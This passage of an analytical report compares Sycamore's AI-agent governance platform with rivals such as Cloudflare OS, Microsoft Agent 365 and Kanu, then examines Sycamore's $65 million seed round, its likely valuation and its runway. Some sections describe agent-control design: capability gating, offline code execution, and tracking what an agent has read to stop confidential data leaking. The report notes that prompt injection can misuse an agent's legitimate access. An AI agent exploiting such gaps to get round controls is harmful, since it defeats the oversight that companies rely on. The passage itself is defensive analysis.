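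Agents also write code, which could bypass these limits. Cloudflare OS therefore runs that code without an internet connection, so it can reach the outside world only through the capabilities the agent already has. At PocketOS, a Gatekeeper would have held the token, and the agent's code couldn't have contacted the cloud provider without a capability.

Cloudflare learned from its first version that controlling what an agent can reach isn't enough. That version let agents use company systems through the Model Context Protocol, which showed what tools an agent could call but not what records it had seen. This became a problem when employees started sharing their agents' work, because someone without access to a confidential table could open a chart made from it.

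The new version keeps a list of everything an agent has read and attaches it to the agent's work. Suppose the invoice agent reads the contract with the negotiated hinge price of $3.80 and produces a chart of spending on hinges. When a warehouse worker opens the chart, Cloudflare OS checks whether the worker may see the contract, and blocks access if not. Sycamore's plan for four levels of memory could fail in this case if notes lose their restrictions when they are promoted. Cloudflare OS can also use the list to restrict the agent, for instance by stopping it from sending messages outside the company after it has read the contract.

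This could become too strict. If a monthly report drew on 1,500 invoices and one confidential contract, nobody without access to the contract could open the report, even if it contained only a total. Someone has to decide when a total is safe to share, and Jones and Carter don't describe how a company would do that. Employees who find the rule annoying may start copying figures into emails.

Capabilities also can't stop a prompt injection that misuses access the agent needs. A company needs a Gatekeeper for every system it wants to protect this way. Cloudflare can supply these for popular services, but the manufacturer would have to write or commission one for a 20-year-old accounts program.

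Based on Cloudflare's design, a buyer could ask Sycamore what a new agent can access, who holds the passwords, and who can see what an agent makes from confidential data. Sycamore hasn't published its answers. It may have good ones, but Cloudflare discovered the problem with confidential data only after its staff had used the first version, so a young company could easily have missed it.

Progressive trust and capabilities would work well together. In Cloudflare OS, a person decides which capabilities to grant, and Jones and Carter don't suggest basing that decision on the agent's record. If the two were combined, a finance manager could let an agent read invoices on the first day and make small payments after several thousand good recommendations.

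Cloudflare OS also competes with Sycamore in building software. Employees can ask for an application in plain language, and an agent writes it and creates a separate database for it. Others can copy the application without receiving the original's data or access. The code for Cloudflare OS is free, but a company has to run it in a Cloudflare account and pay for the AI models.

### The products compared

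The table compares Sycamore with five products from the companies above. A dash means the vendor's description or the coverage cited above doesn't address that point.

| Product | Builds agents or governs them | Other vendors' agents | Identity and permissions | What it logs | On general sale | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Frontier | Both | Yes | Own identity and explicit permissions for each agent | Agents' actions | Selected customers at launch, with wider access promised | Undisclosed at launch |
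| Microsoft Agent 365 | Governs | Yes | Entra identity for each agent, with only the access it needs | Agents and their interactions | Since May 2026 | Licence per user, or part of a bundle |
| Prisma AIRS 3.0 | Governs | Yes | Checks for excessive permissions | – | Launched in March 2026 | – |
| Asymptote Labs | Governs | Yes, in more than 20 harnesses | Rules on prompts and tools | Agents' activity, in one format | Beacon is open source; companies are starting to adopt the paid platform | Beacon is free |
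| Cloudflare OS | Both | Any model, but agents run inside the platform | No access at first, then specific capabilities | Every resource an agent reads | Open source since August 2026 | Free code, plus hosting and models |
| Sycamore | Both, by its own description | Undisclosed | Agents start by observing; details undisclosed | "Auditable" operations; details undisclosed | Early access only | Undisclosed |

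Sycamore's row has gaps partly because Sycamore is new. OpenAI also published no prices when it launched Frontier, and a product that is still changing is hard to document. But Cloudflare published its platform's design within months of first using it, so a company can be open about a platform at an early stage.

The most important gap for a large company is in the column on other vendors' agents. Lightspeed's description of Sycamore doesn't make clear whether the platform can control other companies' agents. If it can't, a customer with agents from Salesforce and Microsoft would need a second product to govern them.

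### Redesigning the work

Sycamore's main claim is that it designs a new system for a customer's problem, while others add agents to the way the customer already works. For the manufacturer, adding an agent to the existing process might mean having it investigate the 1,500 mismatched invoices each month. A redesign might start by finding out why there are so many. If one warehouse records part-deliveries a day late, a scanner at the loading dock could prevent hundreds of mismatches, leaving less for an agent to do.

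Salesforce argues for the opposite approach, saying that bringing AI into an established platform is far more efficient than recreating decades of specialised workflows and governance from scratch. Salesforce has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells such a platform, but it has a point, since old processes often contain steps whose reasons nobody wrote down.

Some evidence also supports redesign, which McKinsey found was far more common among the organisations that gained most from AI. This doesn't prove that redesign caused the gains, since well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and using AI. Nor is it evidence that software can do the redesigning. To put in the scanner, someone has to persuade the warehouse manager, find the money and train the staff.

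Consultants have traditionally done that work, so Sycamore competes with them as well as with software vendors. It also competes with companies that write custom software, such as Kanu AI, whose founder, Karan Grover, makes nearly the same complaint as Viswanath. In *Kanu AI exits stealth with $11.7m to turn workflows into software* (Dina, 2026), Grover says companies have spent decades buying software "built around someone else's idea of how they should ...".

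With Kanu, by contrast, employees show the product how they do a task and connect the systems they use, and Kanu turns this into software that runs in the customer's own cloud account. The software uses the customer's existing permissions, shows what it read to reach each conclusion, and can wait for a person's approval. For the manufacturer, Kanu would learn how the clerks resolve mismatches and build software to do the same, but it probably wouldn't suggest the scanner.

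Copying the existing process is less ambitious but easier to check. The manufacturer could give Kanu's software last month's invoices and compare the results with what the clerks did. Progressive trust, Sycamore's own method, begins with the same comparison. But the more Sycamore redesigns the process, the fewer clerks' decisions there may be to compare with, and the customer will then need another way to judge whether the agent deserves more autonomy.

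Kanu says it cut one customer's analysis process from as much as eight weeks to under ten minutes, and that its revenue has more than doubled every quarter since launch. Neither the customer nor the starting revenue is public, so these claims are hard to assess. Still, about a year after its founding, Kanu had about ten employees and was selling through the Amazon and Google cloud marketplaces. When Sycamore announced its round, it had over five times as much money and apparently a similar number of employees, but it offered only early access.

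Sycamore therefore differs less from its rivals than it first appears to. Kanu and Cloudflare OS also create new software for each customer, and OpenAI's engineers help customers design systems. A platform that detects on its own when a customer has asked for the wrong thing would be unusual, but Sycamore hasn't published an example of its platform doing this.

### Bundling against independence

Large vendors can include an agent platform in software that companies already buy. Microsoft (2026) told its resellers in March that a new package, Microsoft 365 E7, would combine its E5 package for large companies with the Copilot assistant and Agent 365. E7 customers pay nothing extra for Agent 365.

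An independent platform therefore has to offer more than the governance a customer already has. Suppose the manufacturer already has E7 and Sycamore charges $200,000 a year (an invented figure). To justify that price, Sycamore's additional features would have to be worth about as much as 33 agents that each save $500 a month.

Bundling has advantages besides price. Microsoft already has records of who works at the customer's company and what each person may access, and the customer's security department has already approved Microsoft as a supplier. A startup has to connect to those records and then pass a security review, which can take months.

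Vendors can also switch agents on by default, as OpenAI did with dots, the always-on assistants it introduced in September. According to Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Dots Billing Moves to January 14, 2027 for Enterprise* (2026), dots became available on 18 November to employees of eligible ChatGPT Enterprise customers unless an administrator opted out. OpenAI had planned to start charging that day but postponed billing by eight weeks, so employees may depend on their dots before their company receives a bill. OpenAI hadn't published its prices in dollars, and work that a dot passes to OpenAI's other agents costs extra.

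The usual argument for an independent platform is that it can cover every vendor's agents and models. Fortune (2026) reported that when Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, was chief executive of the delivery company Instacart, her teams spent months integrating AI tools that each did one job and couldn't communicate with one another. She concluded that companies need one platform for all their agents, which is also a reasonable argument for buying Sycamore.

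But this argument for an independent vendor has weakened, because the large vendors now cover one another's agents. Microsoft's Agent 365 works with dozens of outside products, and OpenAI's *Introducing dots* includes a plan to bring specialised dots to Agent 365.

One better argument for independence is cost. A company that sells AI models has little reason to tell customers that a cheaper rival could do the job. Cloudflare OS lets administrators choose a model for each kind of work, so they don't have to use the most expensive one to summarise emails. Over thousands of agents, this could save more than the platform costs.

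Another is that a vendor shouldn't be the only one keeping records of its own agents' mistakes. If an OpenAI agent overpaid a supplier by $50,000 and the manufacturer wanted compensation, the manufacturer would have a stronger case with logs that OpenAI didn't control. Large vendors could address this by letting customers export complete logs, but customers would still rely on the vendor to record everything.

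An independent platform can also lock customers in. VentureBeat quoted a comment that companies no longer sign multi-year AI contracts because something better may appear next month. Sycamore might benefit, because a company that changes models often will want a platform that doesn't depend on any one of them. But Sycamore plans to store a company's institutional knowledge and generate its applications, so after three years, leaving Sycamore could be much harder than changing models. A buyer should find out whether it could take the knowledge and code with it, and whether they would work anywhere else.

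Sycamore may not stay independent. Palo Alto Networks was buying Koi when it launched Prisma AIRS 3.0, and a larger company might buy Sycamore too. Its platform would then belong to one of the vendors it was meant to treat neutrally.

### What buyers chose in 2026

No survey seems to have asked large companies directly whether they prefer a bundled agent platform or an independent one. Salesforce says there is a clear shift in Britain towards integrated platforms, but gives no figures. The executives in CrewAI's survey cared most about security and governance, but that doesn't show whom they would buy from.

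The 50 million agents in Agent 365 are the best evidence for bundling. They show that many organisations will use a governance product from a supplier they already have, but not that these organisations compared it with alternatives. Likewise, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* confirmed in December that dots were on by default for Enterprise customers, so a count of dots would partly measure how many administrators hadn't changed a setting.

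Independent companies are also doing well. International Business Times' *Salesforce Ex-CEO's AI Startup Sierra Hits $30 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported in November that Sierra, which sells agents to large companies, had raised $1.75 billion and roughly doubled its valuation in six months, though a valuation reflects what investors expect. Sierra's success suggests that companies will buy specialised agents from an independent vendor. Sierra is also one of OpenAI's partners on Frontier, so companies might run those agents on a large vendor's platform.

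If this became the usual pattern, it would be difficult for Sycamore, because companies would already have governance from Microsoft or OpenAI and would look to startups mainly for agents that do a particular job well. Sycamore would then have to sell its governance to companies that don't trust their main supplier to provide it, or sell the software its platform generates, a market where Kanu, Cloudflare and the consultants already compete.

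## Why would investors put $65 million into a seed round?

American software startups raised a median of $4.1 million in seed rounds in the first half of 2026, at a valuation of $24.3 million, according to *VC Startup Fundraising Benchmarks From 1000 Rounds* (Walker, 2026). The figures come from companies that use Carta's software to keep track of who owns their shares. Sycamore's $65 million was about 16 times the median.

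After the seed round, startups raise rounds named by letter, starting with Series A. In Carta's data, the median software round doesn't approach the size of Sycamore's seed until Series D, when it reaches $63 million at a valuation of $789 million. By then a company has normally had years of sales.

Figures from other databases are similar. PitchBook (2026) puts the median seed round across all industries at about $3 million. According to Cryptorank's copy of the Crunchbase article *The Largest Recent Seed Rounds Are All For AI Companies*, 9% of seed rounds reach $10 million, up from 2% in 2018.

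Sycamore's round is far from the largest. Crunchbase counted 27 seed rounds of more than $100 million worldwide between the start of 2025 and spring 2026, including one of $1.03 billion. Fortune (2026) reported in January 2026 that rounds of at least $100 million made up more than 40% of the year's seed and Series A money so far. But most of the biggest recent seed rounds went to companies that apply AI to the physical world, such as makers of robots and chips. Those companies need expensive equipment, while Sycamore mainly needs engineers and computing time.

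### What the investors may have paid

Seed valuations were rising quickly when Sycamore raised its money. *At early stages of VC, rising round sizes and record-breaking valuations* (Dowd, 2026) reports that the median post-money valuation in Carta's data rose from $18 million at the end of 2024 to $24 million at the end of 2025. PitchBook (2026) found a median of $18.4 million in the first quarter of 2026, but that is a pre-money valuation, which excludes the new investment, so the two figures are closer than they look.

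Valuations of the most expensive rounds rose much faster. Walker found that the 95th percentile, the valuation that only one seed round in 20 exceeds, went from $72.2 million to $200.4 million in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Location accounts for some of the spread. In 2025, the 95th percentile was $162 million in the Bay Area, where Sycamore is based, and $64 million in the rest of the country, according to Sierra Ventures' *Inception Investing in 2026 According to Data*.

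The rise may not have reached ordinary startups everywhere. *The Entrepreneurs Report* (2026), a summary of startup financing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, describes seed valuations as cooling in the same quarter that Carta recorded its highest prices at the top of the market.

Sycamore disclosed no valuation, but it was almost certainly in the top 5%. At a valuation of $200 million, Sycamore would have had to sell about a third of its shares to raise $65 million, while the median software startup sells 18% in its seed round.

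The startup database Dealroom estimates Sycamore's valuation at $250 million to $500 million. That would mean investors bought 13% to 26% of the company if the figures are post-money, or 12% to 21% if they are pre-money. The range is so wide, and so close to what ordinary seed terms would imply, that Dealroom may have worked backwards from the size of the round. Its estimate shouldn't count as independent evidence of the price.

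PitchBook warns that even an official valuation is usually the highest price anyone paid in the round, and that other investors may have paid less. It also notes that many of the largest rounds arrive in instalments or include money promised earlier. Sycamore hasn't said whether either applies to its $65 million.

### Four similar companies

Several other young companies that sell AI software to businesses raised similar amounts within a year of Sycamore's round, but gave their rounds different labels. A dash means no figure is available.

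| Company | Amount | How the company raised it | Valuation | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycamore | $65 million | One seed round | Undisclosed | About six months |
| Hone | $60 million | One seed round | $285 million | About five months |
| NewCore | $66 million | $16 million pre-seed, then $50 million seed | $300 million | – |
| Hang Ten Systems | $53 million | A second round, five weeks after a first seed round | – | – |
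| SolveAI | $50 million | $5 million pre-seed, then $45 million Series A | – | Eight months when announced |

Hone is the closest match. It builds agents that take continuing responsibility for a business result, and *AI Agent Start-Up Hone Raised a $60 Million Seed Round* (2026) reports that Benchmark and Index Ventures led the round in October. NewCore raised a similar amount to Sycamore, $66 million, but across two rounds with different lead investors, according to Dina (2026) in *NewCore raises $66m to give AI agents an identity*.

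SolveAI went from a small pre-seed round to a Series A without raising a large seed round. It incorporated in July 2025, raised the pre-seed in August and closed the Series A in November, according to Garfinkle (2026), in *SolveAI, at eight months old, raises $50 million*. It was therefore younger at its Series A than Sycamore was when it announced its seed. SolveAI had 11 employees when Garfinkle wrote about it, and Sycamore apparently had about ten. Customers and later investors may take the word "seed" to mean that a company is at an early stage, but they can't infer much from it about how much money the company has.

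The two disclosed valuations allow a rough estimate of Sycamore's. If they are post-money figures, Hone sold 21% of its shares for $60 million, and NewCore sold about 17% for $50 million in its seed round. If Sycamore sold either fraction for $65 million, its valuation would be $309 million or $390 million. This assumes that Viswanath got similar terms, but he might have got better ones because of his record, or worse ones because he raised the money before prices peaked.

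### What a tenfold return would take

Seed investors expect to lose money on many of their companies, so they look for a few that could return their investment many times over. The following calculation illustrates this with a target return of ten times the investment and an assumed valuation of $325 million, at which the investors would own 20% of the company.

They wouldn't keep the whole 20%. Each time a startup sells new shares, the existing owners' fraction shrinks, which investors call dilution. In Walker's figures, the median software company sells 18% at Series A, 12% at Series B, just under 10% at Series C and 8% at Series D. If Sycamore did the same and its first investors bought no more shares, they would be left with

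20% × 0.82 × 0.88 × 0.90 × 0.92 ≈ 12%

A tenfold return on $65 million is $650 million. For 12% of the company to be worth that much, Sycamore would have to sell for about $5.4 billion or reach that value on the stock market. Across Dealroom's range, the required value would be $4.2 billion to $8.4 billion. An investor in the median seed round would get a tenfold return from a sale at about $400 million.

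In July 2026 the data security company Cyera agreed to buy Oasis Security, which works on the security of AI agents, in a deal valued at $1 billion, less than a fifth of the $5.4 billion figure above. Zorz (2026), in *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals*, mentions the deal as a sign of demand in the field. If Sycamore sold for $1 billion after four more rounds, its seed investors would receive about $120 million, less than double their money, after what might be many years. If it sold before raising again, they would receive $200 million, about three times what they put in.

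But some outcomes are much larger. SpaceX announced in 2026 that it would pay $60 billion for Cursor, the programming tool that PocketOS was using. At that price, a 12% stake would be worth $7.2 billion. Even a 1% chance of such a sale would be worth $72 million on average, slightly more than the whole round.

This probably best explains why sensible investors accept prices that look absurd for a company without known revenue. It is also a weakness of their method, because nobody can tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance, and at 0.1% the same prospect is worth only $7 million. Walker makes the related point that, at a first meeting, the rare startup that will repay an entire fund can look the same as one that merely seems exciting, or even worse.

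### How long the money would last

Suppose, using invented figures, that Sycamore employs 50 people, each costing $400,000 a year in salary, benefits and office space. It would spend $20 million a year on staff, so the $65 million would last just over three years. If running AI models cost another $10 million a year, the money would last a little over two years.

With ten employees, by contrast, salaries alone would take 16 years to use up the money, so the investors must expect Sycamore to hire quickly, spend heavily on computing, or both. The median seed round of $4.1 million would pay those ten people for about a year.

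### The investors' reasons

The investors put the founder first when they explain the deal publicly. In Sycamore's release, Raviraj Jain of Lightspeed called Viswanath "one of the few founders who has built enterprise platforms at true global scale". Jeevankumar wrote that Viswanath was "a big part of why we jumped at the chance to invest this early" and credited him with technical skill and an understanding of the people who have to run such systems.

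Investors can reasonably look at a founder's record when a company has little else to examine. Viswanath has managed a large engineering organisation through a difficult change, and big customers may be willing to talk to him. But at Atlassian he took over products that tens of thousands of customers already used, so his record is weaker evidence that he can find the first customers for an unfinished product.

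Thomas Laffont of Coatue focused on the market. "Enterprises need a trust and governance layer before autonomy can scale," he said. He called Sycamore's opportunity a "Big F Idea", Coatue's name for a market that expands its whole category. The surveys of large companies support his view of what buyers look for in a platform more strongly than his view of what holds their projects back. Rivals could also take most of the market's growth.

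The third reason is speed. Jeevankumar wrote that Sycamore was "moving with the urgency the market requires". In its report on the quarter when Sycamore announced its round, PitchBook argued more generally that AI changes so fast that companies with plenty of cash can move quickly and win. According to the report on Hone, the winners may be those that collect data on how companies work before their rivals do. An agent platform that has learned a customer's habits would be hard to replace, so a year's head start could be worth a lot.

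Speed is a better argument for a large round than founder Viswanath's record, which would justify a small investment as well as a large one. But that argument holds only if Sycamore can turn money into progress quickly. Hiring 40 good engineers takes months, and a large bank decides how long its own security review will take.

All these statements come from announcements meant to promote the company. They don't mention the price, the terms or what might go wrong, which the investors probably considered in private.

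Two other explanations are more mundane. The first is the size of the investors. Lightspeed manages more than $40 billion and Coatue $70 billion. If Coatue bought all of a typical $4.1 million seed round and got ten times its money back, it would receive $41 million, or about 0.06% of the assets it manages. A firm that size needs to invest larger sums for a success to matter. The second is that an early investment can put a firm in a good position to buy more shares later, once it knows how the company is doing.

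The valuation may also be mostly a by-product of the round's size. Andy Triedman, an investor at Theory Ventures, told Dowd that rounds have grown while founders still sell roughly the usual fraction of their companies, so valuations have to rise. If Viswanath wanted $65 million and both sides thought 20% was normal, the valuation would be $325 million without anyone having worked out that Sycamore was worth that. Founders sometimes also raise more than they planned to. Auxia, a marketing software company, told Dowd that it did so because investors wanted to put more in.

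### The case against so much money

The price creates expectations before customers have shown that they want the product. According to an analysis by the investment firm DataTribe, reported by Zorz, a startup now needs about $3 million in annual recurring revenue (income from continuing subscriptions) for a strong Series A. The median software company is valued at $80 million at that stage. By the same ratio, a valuation of $325 million would require about $12 million in recurring revenue. If each customer paid $200,000 a year, Sycamore would need about 60 customers.

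This is only a rough guide, since investors pay more for faster growth. But a company that raises its seed round at the median price can disappoint its investors somewhat and still raise its next round at a higher price, while Sycamore has much less room to disappoint them.

Its next round could therefore be harder. An ordinary Series A at $80 million would be a 75% cut from $325 million. Even among AI companies, the median pre-money valuation at Series B was $267 million in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook. To avoid a lower price, Sycamore would have to persuade investors at its second round that it was worth more than most AI companies are at their third. Sycamore would also have more competition, because the number of seed-funded startups has grown since early 2025 while Series A rounds have stayed roughly flat.

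A down round is a funding round at a lower price than the last one. It can make employees' share options worthless and discourage new staff and customers. Down rounds were fairly rare in early 2026. They made up 11.4% of rounds on Carta, about half their 2023 peak, according to the company's *State of Private Markets* (2026). But that rate leaves out companies that couldn't raise money at any price.

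Sycamore doesn't need to raise money soon. With three years of cash, it can wait until its results justify the price, while a startup with $4 million has to go back to investors within about a year. This advantage depends on Sycamore spending slowly enough to make the cash last three years, which is hard to reconcile with the argument for speed.

Too much money can also make it easier to avoid decisions. A company with $4 million would have to pick one of the three parts of Viswanath's product and find out within months whether anyone would pay for it. Sycamore can afford to start all of them, along with a research programme. If customers want only the controls on agents, the company may take longer to notice.

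Crunchbase's writer sees the same freedom as a benefit, because founders can work on very ambitious projects without doing everything cheaply. That is right for projects that can't work on a small scale, such as designing a new chip. An agent platform depends less on scale. Its parts are more useful together, but a company can start with less money, as Asymptote Labs has by selling a narrow agent security product on a $5.5 million round.

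### How companies with large seed rounds have fared

No public study seems to have followed companies with very large seed rounds long enough to show whether their investors did well. Crunchbase says it is too soon to tell. Rounds this large were rare until recently. In the second quarter of 2021, near the height of the last boom, 95% of seed valuations on Carta were at or below $49.9 million.

The evidence is indirect. Walker notes that startups in the top tenth at seed do not always raise in the top tenth at Series A, and expects that most companies whose investors paid the steep new prices of 2026 won't prove worth it. PitchBook's *Emerging Tech Indicator* (2025) is more encouraging. It follows a selected group of startups whose median rounds at seed or before were 2.8 times the usual size, and suggests that the extra money could widen the group's historical difference from other startups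 in valuation growth and in sales and listings. But investors chose those companies because they looked promising, so the money may not have caused the difference.

The investor Nnamdi Iregbulem estimates that only 4% of seed-stage startups move on to the next stage each quarter (cited in Dominguez, 2026, *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*). At that rate, about 39% would do so within the three years that Sycamore's money might last. The estimate covers all seed-funded startups, and a well-financed company with a famous founder probably has better odds.

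Iregbulem also found that investors in new seed rounds pay ten times what the median existing seed-stage startup is worth. Many startups evidently lose most of their value unannounced, because a company doesn't have to publish a lower price unless it raises money again.

Investors may overpay during a boom. Shares in companies that last raised money in 2021, during the last boom, now sell privately for 59.1% less than they did then, according to *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026). That figure exaggerates the risk of buying at a peak, because most of the companies that did well have raised money again and dropped out of the group. The group also includes companies much older than Sycamore. Nobody appears to have compared founders with similar records who raised different amounts, which would be a useful test of large seed rounds.

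### Coatue's two roles

Coatue's partners had worked with Viswanath for about three years before the firm co-led his round. They had seen which companies he recommended, how he judged engineers, and whether he changed his mind when he was wrong. An outside investor would have to guess at much of this from a few meetings and calls to former colleagues.

The same closeness makes Coatue less detached. It is harder to turn down a friend than a stranger, and a firm may want to stay on good terms with a former partner. Coatue might have paid too much out of loyalty, or got a bargain because Viswanath didn't look hard for other offers.

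Laffont's enthusiasm for the market also isn't fully independent of Viswanath's. Viswanath led Coatue's AI and enterprise investments, so he probably helped form the firm's view that companies needed a way to govern agents. When Coatue says his startup fits that view, it is partly agreeing with its own former partner. This doesn't make the view wrong, but Coatue and Viswanath shouldn't count as two separate sources of support for it.

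Lightspeed's investment is partial independent evidence that the price was reasonable, because the firm had no known employment tie to Viswanath and agreed to invest at that price. The strength of this evidence depends on how much Lightspeed invested. Carta's *AI and Hardware Lead Hottest Startup Sectors for Seed* reports that the lead investor's median share of a seed round rose from 51% to 61% over a year. If Coatue and Lightspeed together took 61% of Sycamore's round, they invested about $40 million. A $20 million investment from Lightspeed would show serious confidence, while $2 million would show little more than interest.

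Lightspeed may also have relied on Coatue's knowledge of the founder, which would be sensible but would make Lightspeed's judgment less independent. PitchBook describes 2026 as an era of "consensus deals", in which large funds crowd into the same few companies. A next round led by a new investor with access to Sycamore's revenue figures would be a better check.

### Funding after the fall in AI shares

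Shares in AI companies fell sharply in autumn 2026. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% on 5 November, leaving it about 12% below its October record.

Private funding has not clearly dropped so far. AlleyWatch's *The Weekly Notable Startup Funding Report* (2026) listed 27 American deals worth $2.7 billion in the week before the fall and 24 worth $5.8 billion in the week of the fall. The next two lists totaled $4 billion and $1.1 billion, but the list for the week to 5 December had 30 deals worth $9.5 billion. Sierra's $1.75 billion round also became public in November.

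These lists are weak evidence. AlleyWatch chooses notable deals, so the number of deals stays near 25 almost whatever happens, and one very large round can double the total. Its summaries for the weeks to 21 November and 5 December also name the same three companies first, which suggests that someone reused part of the text. Investors usually agree on a round weeks or months before the company announces it, so many of these deals probably predate the fall.

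New York's figures have the same limitation. Startups there raised $1.02 billion in November, and by then they had already raised $8.92 billion more in 2026 than in all of 2025, according to AlleyWatch (2026).

Bishop (2026) reported in *Rocket fuel* in October that American venture funding had already fallen by 40% between the second and third quarters. But a single $65 billion investment in Anthropic had inflated the second-quarter total. DataTribe looked only at rounds from seed to Series E and found that the third quarter was the second-best since the 2021 peak by money invested. Seed valuations did dip that quarter, before the shares fell.

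The clearest signs of strain in October were among companies that borrow to build data centres. Dominguez notes that bonds issued by one of them, CoreWeave, were yielding 15%, and that another, Firmus, had cancelled its plan to go public. Seed-stage startups have little debt and are years away from a listing, so trouble in the public markets normally reaches them later. Late-round investors, who hope to sell on the stock market soon, start paying less, and earlier-round investors then lower their prices to match. Coatue could be affected sooner than most because it invests in public companies as well as private ones.

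Sycamore raised its money seven months before prices fell, so it has probably avoided the immediate problem. If prices are still low when it needs more money, it could have improved its business considerably and still have to accept a lower valuation than its investors agreed to in March.
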